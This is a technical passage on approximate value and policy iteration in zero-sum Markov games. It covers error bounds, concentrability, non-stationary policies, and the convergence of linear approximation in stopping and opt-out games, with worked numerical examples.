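Suppose an agent in the exit game estimates the value of the state where the players act at 0.5 instead of its true value, 0.760. In the agent's matrix game, staying together is then worth 0.45, so the agent stays with probability 1/(2 − 0.45) = 0.645. It collects 0.645 on average against an opponent that always leaves and 0.846 against one that always stays. The policy therefore guarantees 0.645, which is 0.115 less than the true value.

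The operator raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.645, so the residual is 0.145. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.145/0.1 = 2.61. The agent can never collect more than 1 in this game, so the bound says nothing. Other estimates from value iteration give the following results:

| Estimate | Residual | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.500 | 9.00 | 0.260 |
| 0.500 | 0.145 | 2.61 | 0.115 |
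| 0.645 | 0.059 | 1.07 | 0.055 |
| 0.705 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 0.732 | 0.014 | 0.24 | 0.014 |

From the second row on, the bound is between 17 and 23 times the actual loss. This game ends, but the bound must also hold for games that never end, where the same error reduces the agent's payoff in every round. The bound also allows V* and V_π to lie on opposite sides of TV, but here V_π equals TV, so only the distance between V* and TV contributes.

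The loss also depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low, which the residual does not show. An agent that estimates the value at 1, which is 0.240 too high, overvalues continued play and stays with probability 0.909. The opponent responds by always staying, which holds the agent to 0.5. The resulting loss of 0.260 is more than twice the loss from an estimate of 0.5, although 1 is slightly closer to the true value and has a smaller residual (0.091).

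Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) prove in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that when both players compute their minimax policies from the same estimate, neither can gain more than 2γδ/(1 − γ) by switching to a best response. They note that this bound is tighter than the corresponding theorems of Williams and Baird. With the estimate 0.5, both players in the exit game stay with probability 0.645, and the agent earns 0.732 on average. The agent could raise that to 0.846 by always staying, and the opponent could lower it to 0.645 by always leaving, so neither can gain more than 0.114.

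The result follows from the argument above. With both players' policies fixed, the operator also maps V to TV, so the value of the pair lies within γδ/(1 − γ) of TV, as does the value of a best response by either player. The constant in the agent's own guarantee matches Lagoudakis and Parr's tightened one. The example with states A and B shows that this constant cannot be smaller without further assumptions about the game.

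### Why small errors can cost nothing in an MDP

The residual bound is the same for MDPs and games, but small errors affect the two differently. An MDP has finitely many pure policies, so there is a smallest loss among those that are not optimal. Once the bound falls below that loss, the greedy policy must be optimal.

Suppose that in every state the best action is worth at least Δ more than any other, a margin called the action gap. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the true value and ε is less than Δ/2, the best action still has the highest estimate, because its estimate is at most ε too low and the others are at most ε too high. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) uses this fact to show that all Q-functions close enough to Q* have the same greedy policy.

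The exit game against an opponent that tosses a coin is an MDP of this kind. Always staying has value 0.909 and leaving has value 0.5, so the gap is 0.409. A learner whose estimates are all within 0.2 of these values will play optimally.

Against an opponent that chooses its own actions, the agent stays with probability 1/(2 − 0.9V), which changes whenever V does. If its estimate of V is 0.01 too low or too high, the agent loses about 0.005. Halving the error roughly halves the loss, but any nonzero error causes some loss, because the minimax policy must make staying and leaving equally good replies for the opponent. A slightly different probability makes one reply better, and the opponent will choose it.

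This does not apply to every state of every Markov game. An error that shifts every payoff in a state's matrix game equally does no harm there, and neither does a small error where the minimax policy is pure and better by a clear margin. Turn-based games behave like MDPs in every state, because their players always have optimal pure policies. But wherever a player has to mix, a learner with approximate values is likely to be somewhat exploitable.

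### Errors that build up over iterations

So far the estimate has been given. In practice a learner produces it through many rounds of computation, each of which may add an error of its own. To analyse this, Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study a scheme called approximate generalised policy iteration. Each iteration k has two steps:

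1. Greedy step: find a policy π_k that is nearly minimax in the matrix games built from the current values, so that T_π_k V_k₋₁ is at most ε′ below TV_k₋₁ in any state.
2. Evaluation step: apply T_π_k to V_k₋₁ m times, with a total error of at most ε in any state, to get V_k.

With m = 1 the scheme is value iteration, and with unlimited m it is policy iteration, which computes the full guarantee of each policy before improving it. The evaluation is worst-case: the agent's policy stays fixed while the opponent picks its best reply in each of the m steps, which amounts to solving an m-round MDP for the opponent. Schemes that need less computation also hold the opponent's policy fixed, and a later section covers whether they converge. The greedy error ε′ comes from solving the linear programs approximately, and the evaluation error ε comes mostly from fitting the formula.

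After many iterations, the loss of the policy π_k is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² + ε′/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 180 times the evaluation error plus 100 times the greedy error. With γ = 0.99, the factors are 19,800 and 10,000. According to Perolat and colleagues, Stephen Patek obtained this bound for policy iteration in his 1997 thesis. Lagoudakis and Parr, who knew of no earlier error bounds for approximate values in Markov games, were therefore probably not the first to find one.

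In value iteration with exact greedy steps, each iteration shrinks the distance to V* by a factor of γ and then adds at most ε, so in the limit the distance is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). A greedy policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that distance, which gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ)². The first factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors building up in the values, and the second comes from playing a flawed policy in every round. The greedy error has a smaller coefficient because a poorly chosen policy can make the next values too low but never too high.

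The proof for general m takes more work. In an MDP, T_π is linear, so the difference between T_πV and T_πU is γ times an average of the difference between V and U. In a game, the opponent may reply differently to V and to U, and this equation fails. Perolat and colleagues replace it with an inequality. Let σ be the opponent's best reply when the future values are U. If the opponent also uses σ when they are V, it does no better than with its best reply there, so

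T_πV − T_πU ≤ γP_π,σ(V − U)

where P_π,σ contains the transition probabilities under the two policies. With one such substitution at each step, the remainder of the proof is the same as for MDPs. If the second player has no influence, the result reduces to the known MDP bound.

The bound does not contain m, but the choice between value iteration and policy iteration can still matter because the evaluation error ε usually depends on m. In the learning algorithm that Perolat and colleagues build on this scheme, the learner fits a formula after each of the m steps instead of once per iteration. If each fit is off by at most ε, the factor in front of ε becomes 2γ(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9, it is 180 for m = 1, about 737 for m = 5 and 1,800 for unlimited m. Longer evaluation speeds up early progress, but under this analysis it makes the final policy less reliable. Their experiment on the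 board game Alesia, which a later section describes, shows the same trade-off.

Lesner and Scherrer (2015), in *Non-Stationary Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, show that the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is tight for MDPs with every choice of m, and the earlier reasoning extends this to games. Their example is a row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In its simplest version, the agent can move one state to the left with zero reward or stay where it is and receive a negative reward, which is larger in magnitude in states further to the right. Moving left is optimal in every state except state 1, where nothing happens.

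Value iteration starts from the correct values, which are all 0. In the first iteration, the error raises the estimated value of state 2 by ε and lowers that of state 1 by ε. State 2 now looks better than state 1 by 2ε, and the penalty for staying in state 2 is exactly 2γε, so staying looks as good as leaving. In the second iteration, these errors move one state to the right, shrunk by a factor of γ, and new errors of size ε add to them. State 3 then looks better than state 2 by 2ε(1 + γ), and the penalty for staying in state 3 is 2γε(1 + γ), so staying again looks as good as leaving. The same holds for state k after k − 1 iterations, so the greedy policy may stay there forever. As k grows, the penalty per round approaches 2γε/(1 − γ), and the total loss approaches 2γε/(1 − γ)².

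In the exit game, if value iteration makes an error of 0.01 in each step, always in the same direction, the final policy loses about 0.01, far less than the bound of 1.8.

Perolat and colleagues point out that their approach also gives bounds for undiscounted games that end, provided that play has a chance of ending within some fixed number of rounds whatever the players do. The exit game with γ = 1 does not satisfy this condition, because two players who both stay can go on forever.

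### Average errors and concentrability

The bounds so far depend on the largest error in any state, but learners usually fit their value functions by regression, choosing the weights that minimize the average squared error on a sample. Regression can make the average error small without controlling the largest error, and supervised learning theory bounds the average.

If the estimate for the 4×4 soccer game, which has 480 states, is off by 1 in one state and correct in all others, the largest error is 1. The root-mean-square error over all states is only √(1/480), or about 0.046.

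Perolat and colleagues therefore measure errors by an Lp norm, which averages them with weights:

‖h‖_p,σ̄ = (Σ_s σ̄(s) |h(s)|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here σ̄ is the distribution of states in the training sample, and p sets how heavily large errors count. The norm is the root-mean-square error when p = 2 and approaches the largest error as p grows.

A small average error limits the agent's loss only if play visits states about as often as they appear in the sample. In a game, the opponent may be able to steer play into the one state where the estimate is wrong. The bound must therefore include a factor, the concentrability coefficient C, that measures how far play can depart from the sample.

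To compute it, fix a distribution ρ of starting states and let the players follow any sequence of policies for j rounds. For each state, divide the probability that play is there by the probability that σ̄ gives that state. The largest such ratio, over all states and all sequences of policies for both players, is c(j). C is then a weighted average of c(j) over j, with less weight on the distant future. This is the simplest version, and the theorem in the paper also allows averages of the ratio in place of its maximum. After many iterations, the loss averaged over the starting states is at most

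[2γε + ε′] C^(1/p)/(1 − γ)²

where ε and ε′ are now average errors in the Lp norm. Strictly, the two terms have slightly different versions of C, which weight the rounds differently.

In the soccer example, suppose the sample weights all states equally. Since probabilities do not exceed 1, no state's ratio can exceed 480, so C is at most 480. If C were 480, then with p = 2 the factor C^(1/p) would be √480, about 21.9. Multiplying this by the average error of 0.046 gives 1, the same as the largest error. The average-error bound is better than the largest-error bound when errors are spread out or when chance keeps play from concentrating in any state, but not when all the error is in one state that the players can reach at will. If the sample gives no weight to a state that play can reach, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

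In an MDP, the ratio ranges over only the agent's policies, but in a game it must also range over the opponent's, because the proof follows play under the agent's successive policies, and under the minimax policy, against the worst reply to each. These replies aren't known until the computation finishes, so the definition allows for all possible replies. This makes C at least as large as it would be if the opponent's policy were fixed, and often much larger. For example, a sample of games between two strong players may contain almost no positions that arise only after a blunder, but those positions count towards C because some sequence of policies reaches them. Later work on fixed datasets uses weaker coverage conditions.

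The coefficient is also hard to compute, since it depends on every policy in a game too large to solve. It is mainly useful for explaining when a learner with a low average error can still be highly exploitable.

### Playing several policies in turn

Some of the loss in the worst case comes from playing the last policy forever, and the learner can avoid this. Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that a learner using value iteration keep its last ℓ policies and play them in a loop, starting with the newest. The agent uses π_k in the first round, π_k₋₁ in the second and so on back to π_k₋ℓ₊₁, and then starts again with π_k. For MDPs, this non-stationary policy reduces the bound by a factor of (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^ℓ), to

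2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^ℓ))

With ℓ = 1, this is the old bound. Lesner and Scherrer show that the same bound holds for a scheme with any number of evaluation steps, and that it is tight for every ℓ. When ℓ is about 1/(1 − γ), the bound is at most 3.164γε/(1 − γ), which has lost one of its two factors of 1/(1 − γ). The improvement is large when γ is close to 1:

| γ | ℓ | Factor on ε, last policy only | Factor on ε, loop of ℓ policies |
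|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 180 | 27.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,800 | 312 |

A non-stationary policy can help even though some stationary policy is optimal, because of how value iteration works. V_k approximates the value of a game that lasts k rounds and ends with the initial guess as its terminal value, and π_k is the policy for the first round of that game. After that round, k − 1 rounds remain, and the right policy for the next one is π_k₋₁. An agent that plays π_k again in the second round acts as if the continuation were still worth V_k₋₁.

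An agent that plays the policies in the intended order loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), apart from terms that vanish as k grows. Each value V_j differs from T_π_j V_j₋₁ by at most ε, and over the whole sequence these differences add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The agent's guaranteed value is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ) below V_k, which is itself within ε/(1 − γ) of V*. This argument uses only contraction and the greedy step, so it works for games as well as for MDPs.

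In the row of states from the previous example, an agent that always follows π_k stays in state k and is penalized in every round. An agent that follows π_k once is penalized once, and π_k₋₁ moves it left in the next round, because that policy's only mistake is in a different state. In Lesner and Scherrer's harder example, an agent that follows the loop is also penalized repeatedly. The wrong action sends it ℓ − 1 states to the right, so it is back in state k when π_k is next used, and it repeats the mistake once every ℓ rounds.

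The drawback is that the agent has to store ℓ policies in memory. For a learner with 900 weights, 100 policies take only 90,000 weights, but for a large neural network the memory needed can be a serious problem.

In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies...*, Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) extend several of these algorithms to zero-sum games and prove that the bounds improve there too. Their bounds depend on γ, a concentrability coefficient and an error that can come from regression, policy evaluation or computing a best response. In his doctoral thesis, *Apprentissage par Renforcement*, Pérolat (2017) explains that the earlier algorithms' sensitivity to the discount factor motivated this work. He also applies non-stationary strategies to games whose rewards do not sum to zero, but the guarantees there are much looser.

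In tests on randomly generated games, the non-stationary algorithms beat their stationary counterparts, but the source of the error mattered most. Algorithms that had to approximate a best response did worse than those whose error came from regression, even when they had better concentrability coefficients and a better dependence on γ.

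## Stopping games, where linear approximation provably converges

The bounds in the previous section limit how much a player can lose with a given value estimate, but they do not guarantee that a learner will converge if it keeps refitting its estimate. It may not, even if the approximation is linear and the game has only two states. Linear approximation does converge to a unique estimate in stopping games, where the players can end play but cannot influence which states the game moves through before then. Its error also has a much tighter bound in these games.

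### Linear approximation and the projected fixed point

For state values, the linear formula is V̂(s) = φ₁(s)w₁ + … + φₖ(s)wₖ. Applying the minimax operator T to V̂ usually gives a function that the formula cannot represent. The learner then applies the projection Π, which replaces this function with the closest one that the formula can represent, measured in the Lp norm from the previous section with p = 2 and weights ρ(s). Ordinary least-squares regression computes this projection if each state s makes up a share ρ(s) of the data.

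A function V̂ is a projected fixed point if V̂ = ΠTV̂, meaning that applying the operator T and then refitting the linear approximation with Π gives V̂ again. If T is a contraction and Π never increases distances in the same norm, then ΠT is also a contraction, so there is exactly one projected fixed point and repeatedly applying T and refitting converges to it.

The two conditions hold in different norms. Shapley's argument shows that T is a contraction for the largest difference in any state, but a projection can increase that difference. For example, two states might have equal weights and a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The closest fit to a function that equals 1 in both states then has w = 0.6, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 1.2, so the largest value grows from 1 to 1.2. In the weighted distance, a projection never moves two functions further apart,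 because it is orthogonal. Convergence therefore depends on whether T is also a contraction in the weighted distance.

### Evaluating one fixed policy

It is a contraction if both players' policies are fixed and the weights are chosen well. With fixed policies, the game is a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, s′) and expected rewards R(s), and T becomes R + γPV. If play keeps returning to every state, the chain has a stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Let ρ be this distribution, and let D be the difference between two value functions. Then

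Σ_s ρ(s)[Σ_s′ P(s, s′)D(s′)]² ≤ Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_s′ P(s, s′)D(s′)² = Σ_s′ ρ(s′)D(s′)²

The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The equality holds because one step of the chain leaves its stationary distribution unchanged. Averaging over next states therefore never increases the weighted distance, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

Temporal-difference learning (TD) finds the projected fixed point from observed transitions. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

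w ← w + α[r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)]φ(s)

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) instead collects many transitions and solves for the weights at which these updates add up to zero. This is a linear system with one equation per weight, so LSTD needs no learning rate.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that TD converges with probability 1 if the features are linearly independent and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. They also show that it is essential to draw states from the distribution ρ, because for any other distribution there are chains and features for which TD diverges. With nonlinear approximation, TD can diverge even when the states come from the chain itself, although they describe their example of this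 as somewhat contrived.

### Why a maximum or minimax breaks the proof

An example decision problem has two states, Left and Right. In each round, the agent chooses which state to visit next. Every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The only feature is 1 in Left and 2 in Right, so with weight w the estimates are w and 2w.

An agent that chooses at random spends half its time in each state. With γ = 0.9, the evaluation operator for this policy assigns both states the value 0.9 × 1.5w = 1.35w, and the projection gives a new weight of 0.6 × 1.35w = 0.81w. Each update therefore shrinks the weight towards 0, as the theory predicts.

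If the operator instead takes the maximum over the two choices, the iteration can diverge on the same data. When w is positive, Right has the higher estimated value, so both states receive the value 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The new weight is 0.6 × 1.8w = 1.08w, which is 8% larger, and the same growth repeats in every iteration. With a reward of 1 in every round, the true values are 10, but the projected equation has no solution. A positive w would have to satisfy w = 0.6 + 1.08w, whose only solution is negative, and a w of 0 or less would have to satisfy w = 0.6 + 0.54w, whose only solution is positive.

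The maximum selects the policy that always goes to Right, but the data come from a policy that visits both states equally. Data from the selected policy would put all the weighting on Right, and w would then shrink by a factor of 0.9. But the selected policy changes with w, and so does the weighting needed, so no single ρ makes the operator a contraction for every policy the maximum might select.

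This example is also a Markov game in which the opponent has only one action, so the minimax operator has the same problem. Fixing only the agent's policy does not solve it, because a minimum over the opponent's actions remains. Lagoudakis and Parr therefore conclude that minimax-Q with linear approximation would have the same guarantees as Q-learning with linear approximation, which they describe as "essentially none".

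Restricting the formula can guarantee convergence. Lagoudakis and Parr point to Gordon's 1995 work on averagers, which estimate each state's value as a weighted average of the fitted values. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two sets of values, so averagers converge in every discounted Markov game. However, most sets of features, including the one above, are not averagers.

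### Optimal stopping

The other way out is to restrict the game. In an optimal stopping problem, one agent watches a Markov chain and decides when to stop. Stopping in state s pays G(s) and ends the process, and continuing pays g(s). Selling an asset is the standard example, since a small investor can choose when to sell but cannot move the price. The Bellman equation is

V(s) = max[ G(s), g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, s′)V(s′) ]

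The operator still contains a maximum, but neither action changes P, so one stationary distribution works for every policy. The maximum is between the value of continuing and a fixed number G(s). If two estimates of the value of continuing differ by d in some state, taking the maximum of each with G(s) leaves them at most d apart. The operator is therefore a contraction with factor γ in the weighted distance, just as it is for a fixed policy.

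Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Approximate Solutions to Optimal Stopping Problems*, used this to prove that a variant of Q-learning converges for any linearly independent features. They call it the first such result for a sequential decision problem. Their bound on the error was 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the features allow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1999), in *Optimal Stopping of Markov Processes*, extend the proof to infinite state spaces and tighten the bound using Pythagoras' theorem. The error V̂ − V* has two perpendicular parts. One is the distance from V* to its projection, which no choice of weights can remove. The other lies within the set of representable functions, and its length is at most γ times that of the whole error, because ΠT is a contraction that leaves V̂ unchanged and sends V* to ΠV*. Hence

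‖V̂ − V*‖² ≤ ‖ΠV* − V*‖² + γ²‖V̂ − V*‖²

and therefore

‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ‖ΠV* − V*‖/√(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the error is at most 2.29 times the smallest achievable error, compared with 10 times under the earlier bound. With γ = 0.99, the factors are 7.1 and 100.

### The opt-out game

Lagoudakis and Parr extend this to two players who move simultaneously. Their opt-out game runs along a Markov chain with rewards R_c(s). In each state, each player either continues or chooses one of several exit actions. The action pair (a, o) ends the game with probability P_h(s, a, o), and the agent then receives R_h(s, a, o). Otherwise the chain moves on with transition probabilities that don't depend on the players' actions. In the example of two business partners, a buy-out by one partner divides the assets according to the contract, perhaps unevenly, and simultaneous buy-outs may force a sale.

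The operator for this game has two parts. The first computes the value of continuing, and the second solves the matrix game over the exits:

(T_cV)(s) = R_c(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, s′)V(s′)

(T_hU)(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(s, a)[P_h(s, a, o)R_h(s, a, o) + (1 − P_h(s, a, o))U(s)]

The minimax operator maps V to T_h(T_cV). In each state, T_h solves the usual linear program for a matrix game whose payoff table is the expression in square brackets.

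T_c is a contraction with factor γ in the distance weighted by the stationary distribution, so it is enough to show that T_h never increases this distance. If two functions U₁ and U₂ differ by d in state s, the two payoff tables for that state differ by at most d in any entry, because every payoff contains U(s) with a coefficient between 0 and 1. By the argument about payoff tables in Shapley's proof, the values of the two matrix games then also differ by at most d.

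Here the bound holds separately in each state, because the change in state s depends only on the difference between U₁ and U₂ in s. Summing the squared changes with any weights ρ shows that T_h is a non-expansion in the ρ-weighted norm. The full operator is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and the opt-out game has a unique projected fixed point whose error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest achievable error.

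The proof fails when actions affect the transition probabilities. The entries of the two payoff tables then differ by γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, o, s′)D(s′), which depends on a and o. In every state, the minimax actions can be ones that lead to the state where the two value functions differ most. In the Left and Right example, two value functions that agree in Left and differ by 1 in Right are √0.5, or about 0.71, apart when both states have weight one half. After one application of the operator they differ by 0.9 in both states, so the distance between them grows to 0.9.

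### A worked example with two states

The exit game is an opt-out game with a single state. T_c multiplies the value by 0.9, and T_h returns the value of the game in which the payoff is 1 when exactly one player exits. A constant feature can represent any value of a single state, so the projection has no effect and the fixed point is the true value, 0.760.

The example needs a second state to show an approximation error. State 1 is the exit game, and state 2 is the same game with half the payoffs, so the agent receives 0.5 if exactly one player leaves. When both stay, the state remains the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The chain spends half its time in each state, so each has weight one half.

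If c is the value of continuing, the matrix game in state 1 has value 1/(2 − c). In state 2 it has value 0.25/(1 − c) if c is at most 0.5. For larger c, the agent should always stay, which guarantees it at least 0.5, and the value is 0.5. Solving the two Bellman equations together gives values of 0.713 for state 1 and 0.467 for state 2.

Now suppose that the learner's only feature is a constant, so both states must have the same estimate w. The value of continuing is then 0.9w in both states, and the projected fixed point is the average of the two matrix-game values:

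w = ½ × 1/(2 − 0.9w) + ½ × 0.5

The solution is w = 0.590, so 0.9w = 0.531, which confirms that the second game has value 0.5. The estimate is 0.123 too low in state 1 and 0.123 too high in state 2, so the weighted error is 0.123. The best constant, the average of the true values, also has an error of 0.123 to three decimals. The theorem's bound is 2.29 times the best constant's error, or 0.282.

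An agent that acts on this estimate stays with probability 0.681 in state 1 and always stays in state 2, while the minimax probabilities are 0.713 and 0.934. Against a best response, which leaves in state 1 and stays in state 2, the agent's values are 0.681 and 0.438, about 0.03 below the true value in each state.

A constant feature is an averager, so convergence in this example follows even without the theorem. A feature that equals 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, which is the feature from the Left and Right example with the states swapped, is not an averager. Repeated refitting still converges with this feature, to estimates of 0.736 and 0.368. Their weighted error is 0.072, compared with 0.070 for the best fit and a bound of 0.160.

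### Learning from single transitions

Computing T_cV requires averaging over all possible next states, but a learner that only observes play sees one next state at a time. It might use the observed value in the matrix game in place of the average. Suppose the learner already has the correct values in the example and is in state 2. With probability 0.8 the next state is state 2, so the learner uses 0.420 as the value of continuing, and the game's value is 0.431. With probability 0.2 the next state is state 1, and the game's value is 0.5. These results average 0.445, but the correct value is 0.467. More data cannot remove this error, because the average of several minimax values generally differs from the minimax value of the average game.

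The remedy is to learn the value of continuing, C(s), instead of V(s). It satisfies

C(s) = R_c(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, s′)(T_hC)(s′)

The expectation is now outside the minimax. The learner solves the matrix game in the next state, where it needs no average, and the result is an unbiased sample of the right-hand side. Its update is

w ← w + α[R_c(s) + γ(T_hĈ)(s′) − Ĉ(s)]φ(s)

Q-functions have the same advantage, so minimax-Q can learn from single transitions. In an opt-out game, though, the value of continuing doesn't depend on the players' actions, so a learner that knows the exit payoffs needs only one function of the state. The operator for C applies the same two steps in the opposite order, so it is also a contraction with factor γ.

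The training data must come from a chain that nobody stops. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's algorithm simulates a single endless trajectory and only calculates the payoff that stopping would have given. This suits a stock price, which keeps moving after an investor sells, but it is harder to arrange when stopping ends the game. If both players in the two-state example follow their minimax policies and each game starts in either state with equal probability, about 59% of the observed rounds are in state 2, because players leave state 1 sooner. The convergence theorem doesn't cover data weighted this way.

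LSTD is harder to extend to the opt-out game than TD because T_h is not linear, so solving a single linear system no longer gives the weights. Lagoudakis and Parr state that the results for both methods extend to this game, but that is true only of the fixed point and its error bound. In the two-state example, the equation for w is quadratic even with one constant feature. Yu and Bertsekas (2006), in *A Least Squares Q-Learning Algorithm for Optimal Stopping Problems*, identified the same difficulty in the single-player case and replaced the nonlinear equation with a sequence of regressions. Each regression uses all the transitions seen so far to fit new weights to targets computed from the previous weights. Applying the same idea to V in the two-state example, with exact averages and starting from w = 0, gives 0.375, 0.489, 0.544, 0.576, 0.587 and 0.590.

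Yu and Bertsekas prove that their method converges with a constant step size, which can be as large as 1. However, each regression requires comparing stopping with continuing again for every past state, and they suggest variants that avoid some of this work. Chen, Devraj and colleagues (2019) studied why Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original algorithm can be slow, and proposed Zap-Q-learning, an alternative designed for the best possible rate of convergence. They prove that it converges with linear function approximation.

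The 1999 paper also shows that the loss from acting on the estimate, averaged over the stationary distribution, is at most 2/((1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)) times the best achievable error in the value of continuing. The same bound holds for the agent's guarantee in the opt-out game, because T_h is still a non-expansion in every state once the agent's policy is fixed. With γ = 0.9 the factor is about 46, so in the two-state example, where the best constant is off by 0.066, the bound is about 3. No payoff in that example exceeds 1, so the bound is as uninformative there as the general ones.

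Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tested their algorithm on a fictitious financial contract. The holder may exercise it at the end of any day and then receives the current price of a stock divided by its price 100 days earlier. The state therefore consists of 100 numbers, far too many for a table. They chose 16 features by hand, including the highest and lowest prices of the period and how long ago they occurred, and ran a million updates. The learned policy earned 1.282 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 1.238 for the best simple rule they tried, which exercises once the ratio passes a fixed threshold. The difference is about 4%, many times the standard error of 0.0022. The value of the optimal policy is unknown, so it is unclear how far the learned policy falls short of it.

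### Dynkin games and quitting games

*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) traces stopping games to Eugene Dynkin, who in 1969 studied two-player zero-sum games in which only one player may stop at each stage. Dynkin proved that these games have a value and that players can get arbitrarily close to it without randomising, for the same reason that pure policies suffice in turn-based games. In 1975 Jacques Neveu allowed simultaneous stopping and gave conditions under which a value exists. A 2001 result showed that a value exists without such conditions if players may randomise, as they must in the exit game.

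Dynkin's model is broader than the opt-out game in that its payoffs may depend on everything observed so far, not only on the current state of a Markov chain. This generality works for existence proofs, but the convergence proof for linear formulas needs the chain and its stationary distribution.

Quitting games are the simplest stopping games. The state and payoffs are the same at every stage, and a player's payoff depends only on who stops first. There may be many players, and their interests need not be opposed. Lagoudakis and Parr note that the opt-out game is narrower than a quitting game because it has two players and a zero-sum payoff, but more general because its payoffs can change along the chain. The exit game without discounting is both a quitting game and an opt-out game.

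With more than two players, even proving that an equilibrium exists is difficult. Simon and colleagues prove that every three-player stopping game has approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating. They prove the same for more players when the players keep observing enough new randomness to use as a public lottery that coordinates who stops. Quitting games have no such randomness, and they leave the general case with more than three players open.

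### Stopping games in recent work

In many applications the players do more than stop. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, study games in which both players steer the chain and either can end it. Rewards may be unbounded, and the discount factor may vary with the state. If player 1 stops, alone or together with player 2, it receives g₁(s), and if only player 2 stops, player 1 receives g₂(s). Let I be the minimax value of continuing. The Bellman equation is then

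V = max[ min(I, g₂), g₁ ]

Unlike in the exit game, players need not randomise when deciding whether to stop, because player 1 gets the same reward from stopping whether or not player 2 also stops. Feng and Guo prove that the operator is a contraction in a weighted maximum norm, which divides the difference in each state by a function that grows with the rewards and takes the largest ratio. Value iteration therefore converges, and for finite games they compute approximate equilibria with linear programs. Because the proof uses a maximum norm, it does not show that value iteration with a linear projection would converge, and the Left and Right example rules out a general guarantee once players can influence which state comes next.

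Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation and Error Bounds for Zero-Sum Stopping Games with Probability Criteria*, study undiscounted games in which one player maximises the probability that the total reward reaches a threshold. They approximate the state space instead of the value function, replacing an infinite set of states with a finite one, and bound the resulting error, which vanishes as the finite set grows. Their value iteration produces two sequences of estimates, and the user can stop computing when the gap between them is small enough. This gives firmer error control than feature-based approximation, but it still needs a table, which limits how many variables can describe a state.

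Work in finance has mostly moved to neural networks, which can represent more functions than a fixed set of features but aren't covered by the convergence theorem for linear approximation. *Deep Learning for the Multiple Optimal Stopping Problem* (Laurière and Talbi, 2025) trains networks to estimate the value function of a single agent that may stop several times. The paper analyses the training error and the error from dividing continuous time into steps. It tests the method on American options, which the holder can exercise at any time, with payoffs that depend on many assets.

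Two-player stopping problems arise when both sides of a contract can end it. *Deep Learning for Energy Market Contracts* (2025) models such a contract as a zero-sum Dynkin game, proves that the contract has a fair value, and approximates the solution with a neural network. *An Entropy Regularized BSDE Approach to Bermudan Options and Games* (2025) studies options with fixed exercise dates and related games, adding a bonus for randomising. Convertible bonds have a similar structure, since the holder can exchange the bond for shares and the issuer can often redeem it early. *A deep learning approach for pricing convertible bonds* (2026) addresses bonds whose terms depend on past share prices.

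*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models an intrusion as a stopping game in which the defender decides when to take defensive action and the attacker decides when to begin and end the intrusion. The thesis proves that equilibria exist and that each player's best response follows a threshold rule. Its algorithm, T-FP, uses fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the other's average past behaviour. T-FP searches over thresholds, which avoids the problem of projected values but works only when best responses have this form. It outperformed an earlier fictitious-play algorithm, and its strategies worked well on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the IT system. Because an intrusion changes how the system behaves afterwards, the attacker's choices affect the Markov chain's transitions, and the opt-out theorem would not apply.

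## Policy iteration in games: proofs and counterexamples

Value iteration converges in every discounted Markov game, but it can be slow. Each step may only multiply the error by γ, so with γ = 0.99 it can take 69 steps to halve the error, and every step requires solving a linear program in each state. Policy iteration is meant to take fewer, larger steps by computing what the current policy earns over the whole future and then improving the policy against those values.

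In a game, a policy's value also depends on the opponent's policy. One version of policy iteration handles this by solving an entire MDP in every iteration, and it always converges. Another solves only a system of linear equations in each iteration, but it can cycle forever.

### Why policies improve steadily in an MDP

Howard introduced policy iteration for MDPs in 1960. Each iteration solves the linear equations V = R_π + γP_πV, one per state, to find the value V_π of the current policy π. It then replaces π with a policy π′ that is greedy for V_π.

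The exit game against an opponent that tosses a coin is an MDP. Suppose the agent's initial policy is to leave, which is worth 0.5. Staying for one round and then leaving would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.725, so the improved policy is to stay. Staying forever is worth 0.909, more than the 0.5 from leaving, so the policy no longer changes. Value iteration from 0 gives 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and 0.872, and approaches 0.909 without reaching it.

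The new policy is never worse than the old one in any state. The greedy step chooses the best actions for the given next-state values, and keeping π was one of its options, so

T_π′V_π = TV_π ≥ T_πV_π = V_π

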